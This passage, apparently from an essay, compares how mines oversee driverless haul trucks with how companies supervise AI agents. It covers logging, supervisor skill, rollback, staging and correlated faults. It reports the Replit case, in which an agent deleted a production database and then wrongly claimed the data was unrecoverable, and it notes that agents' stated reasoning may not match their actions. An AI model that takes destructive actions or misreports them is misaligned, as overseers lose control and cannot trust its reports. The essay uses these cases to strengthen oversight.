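The dozers and the excavator at Wilpinjong now share their positions, but that doesn't mean they share their plans. The new interchange point prompts people to talk. However, the people involved in the 2019 collision had talked shortly beforehand without covering where the dozers were, so the prompt needs to come with an agreed list of what to cover.

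ISO 17757, as the New South Wales guideline quotes it, defines situational awareness as perceiving things and understanding what they mean, and adds only that it "could include" what will happen next. Endsley counts prediction as one of the three levels of situational awareness, and the mine accidents suggest that it shouldn't be optional. The driver of the water cart in 2014 needed to know where the truck was about to turn, and the two field workers in 2019 needed to know what the trucks would do once the last vehicle was gone.

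The shared picture of the site also has to match the actual site. The Western Australian code lists failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into an actual one as a risk. This failure occurred in the water-cart collision the year before.

When several agents work together, each agent's log covers only its own part of the work. Reid and colleagues recommend recording every action and every transfer of work between agents, showing which agent passed what to which, and why. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires such logs. Reid and colleagues also suggest a diagram of how information flows between the agents.

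Agents' actions are easier to record than trucks', because software can log every command exactly, while mine operators have to infer from sensors what happened on a ramp. But a complete log can still be hard to understand. A supervisor can see in a second that a truck is on the wrong road, but it takes longer to see that an agent has misread a contract. The agent's written reasoning may help, although Reid and colleagues point out that it doesn't always match what the agent goes on to do. A dashboard should therefore take its facts from the log of actions rather than the agent's own account.

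ParallelPilot's dashboard helped developers finish more work, but the experiment didn't test whether they caught more mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest a suitable test, in which reviewers would use the records of a finished job to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. The company would measure their accuracy and speed. This is close to SAGAT, except that the questions come after the job is finished.

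### Practice in manual control

Supervisors who never drive gradually lose the ability to drive. The rotation used at some coal mines counters this, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that further automation will leave fewer underground jobs to rotate into. They recommend practising emergency procedures frequently and using simulators to practise for rare events. Under the less demanding Western Australian code, mines should test their emergency plans regularly, including drills for everyone on site, but the code doesn't set a schedule for practising manual control. None of these sources measures whether supervisors who practise take over more successfully.

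The researchers point out that whether lost skill matters depends on whether anyone will need to operate the machines manually again, and in what circumstances. A mine that always tows its broken trucks has less need for people who can drive them.

Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some decisions for people, to maintain their skills and their engagement. But a developer who keeps only small, easy tasks will maintain only the skills those tasks require. When an agent goes wrong, the developer needs to recognise that the work is wrong, but may not need to finish it by hand, since another agent can try again. It would therefore make more sense for developers to practise finding faults in unfamiliar code without AI help. That takes time away from production, and companies already short of reviewers may be as reluctant to spare them as mines are to release controllers for training.

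### Checkpoints and rollback

When an AI agent makes a mistake, software can often restore the affected file or database to an earlier state. Driverless trucks have no equivalent remedy, because a collision can't be undone.

Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. The software saves the code before each of the agent's edits so that the user can restore it. At launch, checkpoints covered edits but not the commands the agent ran, which can do more damage. Rollback also helped after Replit's agent deleted a production database. The agent reported that nobody could restore the data, but the owner tried a rollback and it worked. One recovery is little evidence of how often rollback succeeds, but it shows why a supervisor shouldn't rely on the agent to judge whether a mistake is permanent.

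Rollback gives a supervisor more time to notice a problem, but a supervisor is still needed because a later rollback loses more work. Suppose a shop takes 100 orders an hour and an agent corrupts its database at 10 AM. If a supervisor notices at 10:15, restoring the last good copy loses about 25 orders. If nobody notices until 4 PM, it loses 600, and staff may prefer to repair the damage by hand.

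Undoing an agent's actions also works only inside systems the company controls. Restoring a mailbox doesn't recall a message that somebody has already read, and deleting a leaked report doesn't delete the copies. For these actions, the nearest equivalent is staging, in which the agent prepares the message or payment and the system holds it before release. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to roll back staged actions, stop an agent or switch to manual work, because otherwise they can approve but can't really intervene. They don't give figures for how much difference this makes. A company could measure it by injecting faults into a test copy of its systems and recording how much its staff recover and how quickly.

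### Speed, copies and shared faults

Remedies that depend on a quick human reaction are the least suited to agents. The portable stop device at Wilpinjong is useful because a dozer moves at only 7 km/h. If an agent deletes five emails a second and its owner takes ten seconds to find the stop button, 50 emails are gone. A mail system that keeps deleted messages for 30 days would protect all 50, even without a stop button. Slowing the agent down would also help, and the delay would often matter little, since few people need their inbox sorted in under a minute.

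Agents running on the same model can all make the same mistake at once. Mines have this kind of problem only occasionally, as when a network fault stops many trucks. Suppose that in each round 50 agents do one task each, with a 2% chance of error. If the errors are independent, one task per round goes wrong on average, and five or more go wrong in the same round only about once in 300 rounds. If every error comes from a fault that all the agents share, the average is the same, but all 50 tasks go wrong together about once in 50 rounds.

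Carefully checking five of the 50 results would expose a fault that affected all of them, as long as the supervisor could recognise it, but would have only a 10% chance of catching a single bad result. A few thorough checks therefore suit shared faults better than a quick look at every result, while isolated errors need automatic tests on every result. Reid and colleagues add that agents that pass their tests separately can still fail together, so a company has to test the whole group over many rounds of work.

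Automatic tests are easiest to write for software, where a program can check whether code does what it should. Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where a qualified person has to judge the result, and with long-range planning, where nobody can check whether a plan was the best one. An experienced lawyer may need an hour to judge a contract that an agent drafted in a minute, and none of the mines' remedies shortens that review.

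The regulators' approach is also harder to apply to AI agents. A mine can list most of what a haul truck does, so it has a fair chance of foreseeing how people might encounter one, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond the trial stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent to a narrow task, which makes its behaviour easier to list but makes the agent less useful. Another possibility is to approve each plan instead of approving the agent once. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, so people may examine a plan more carefully than a stream of commands, although they may also have had more reasons to want a plan changed.
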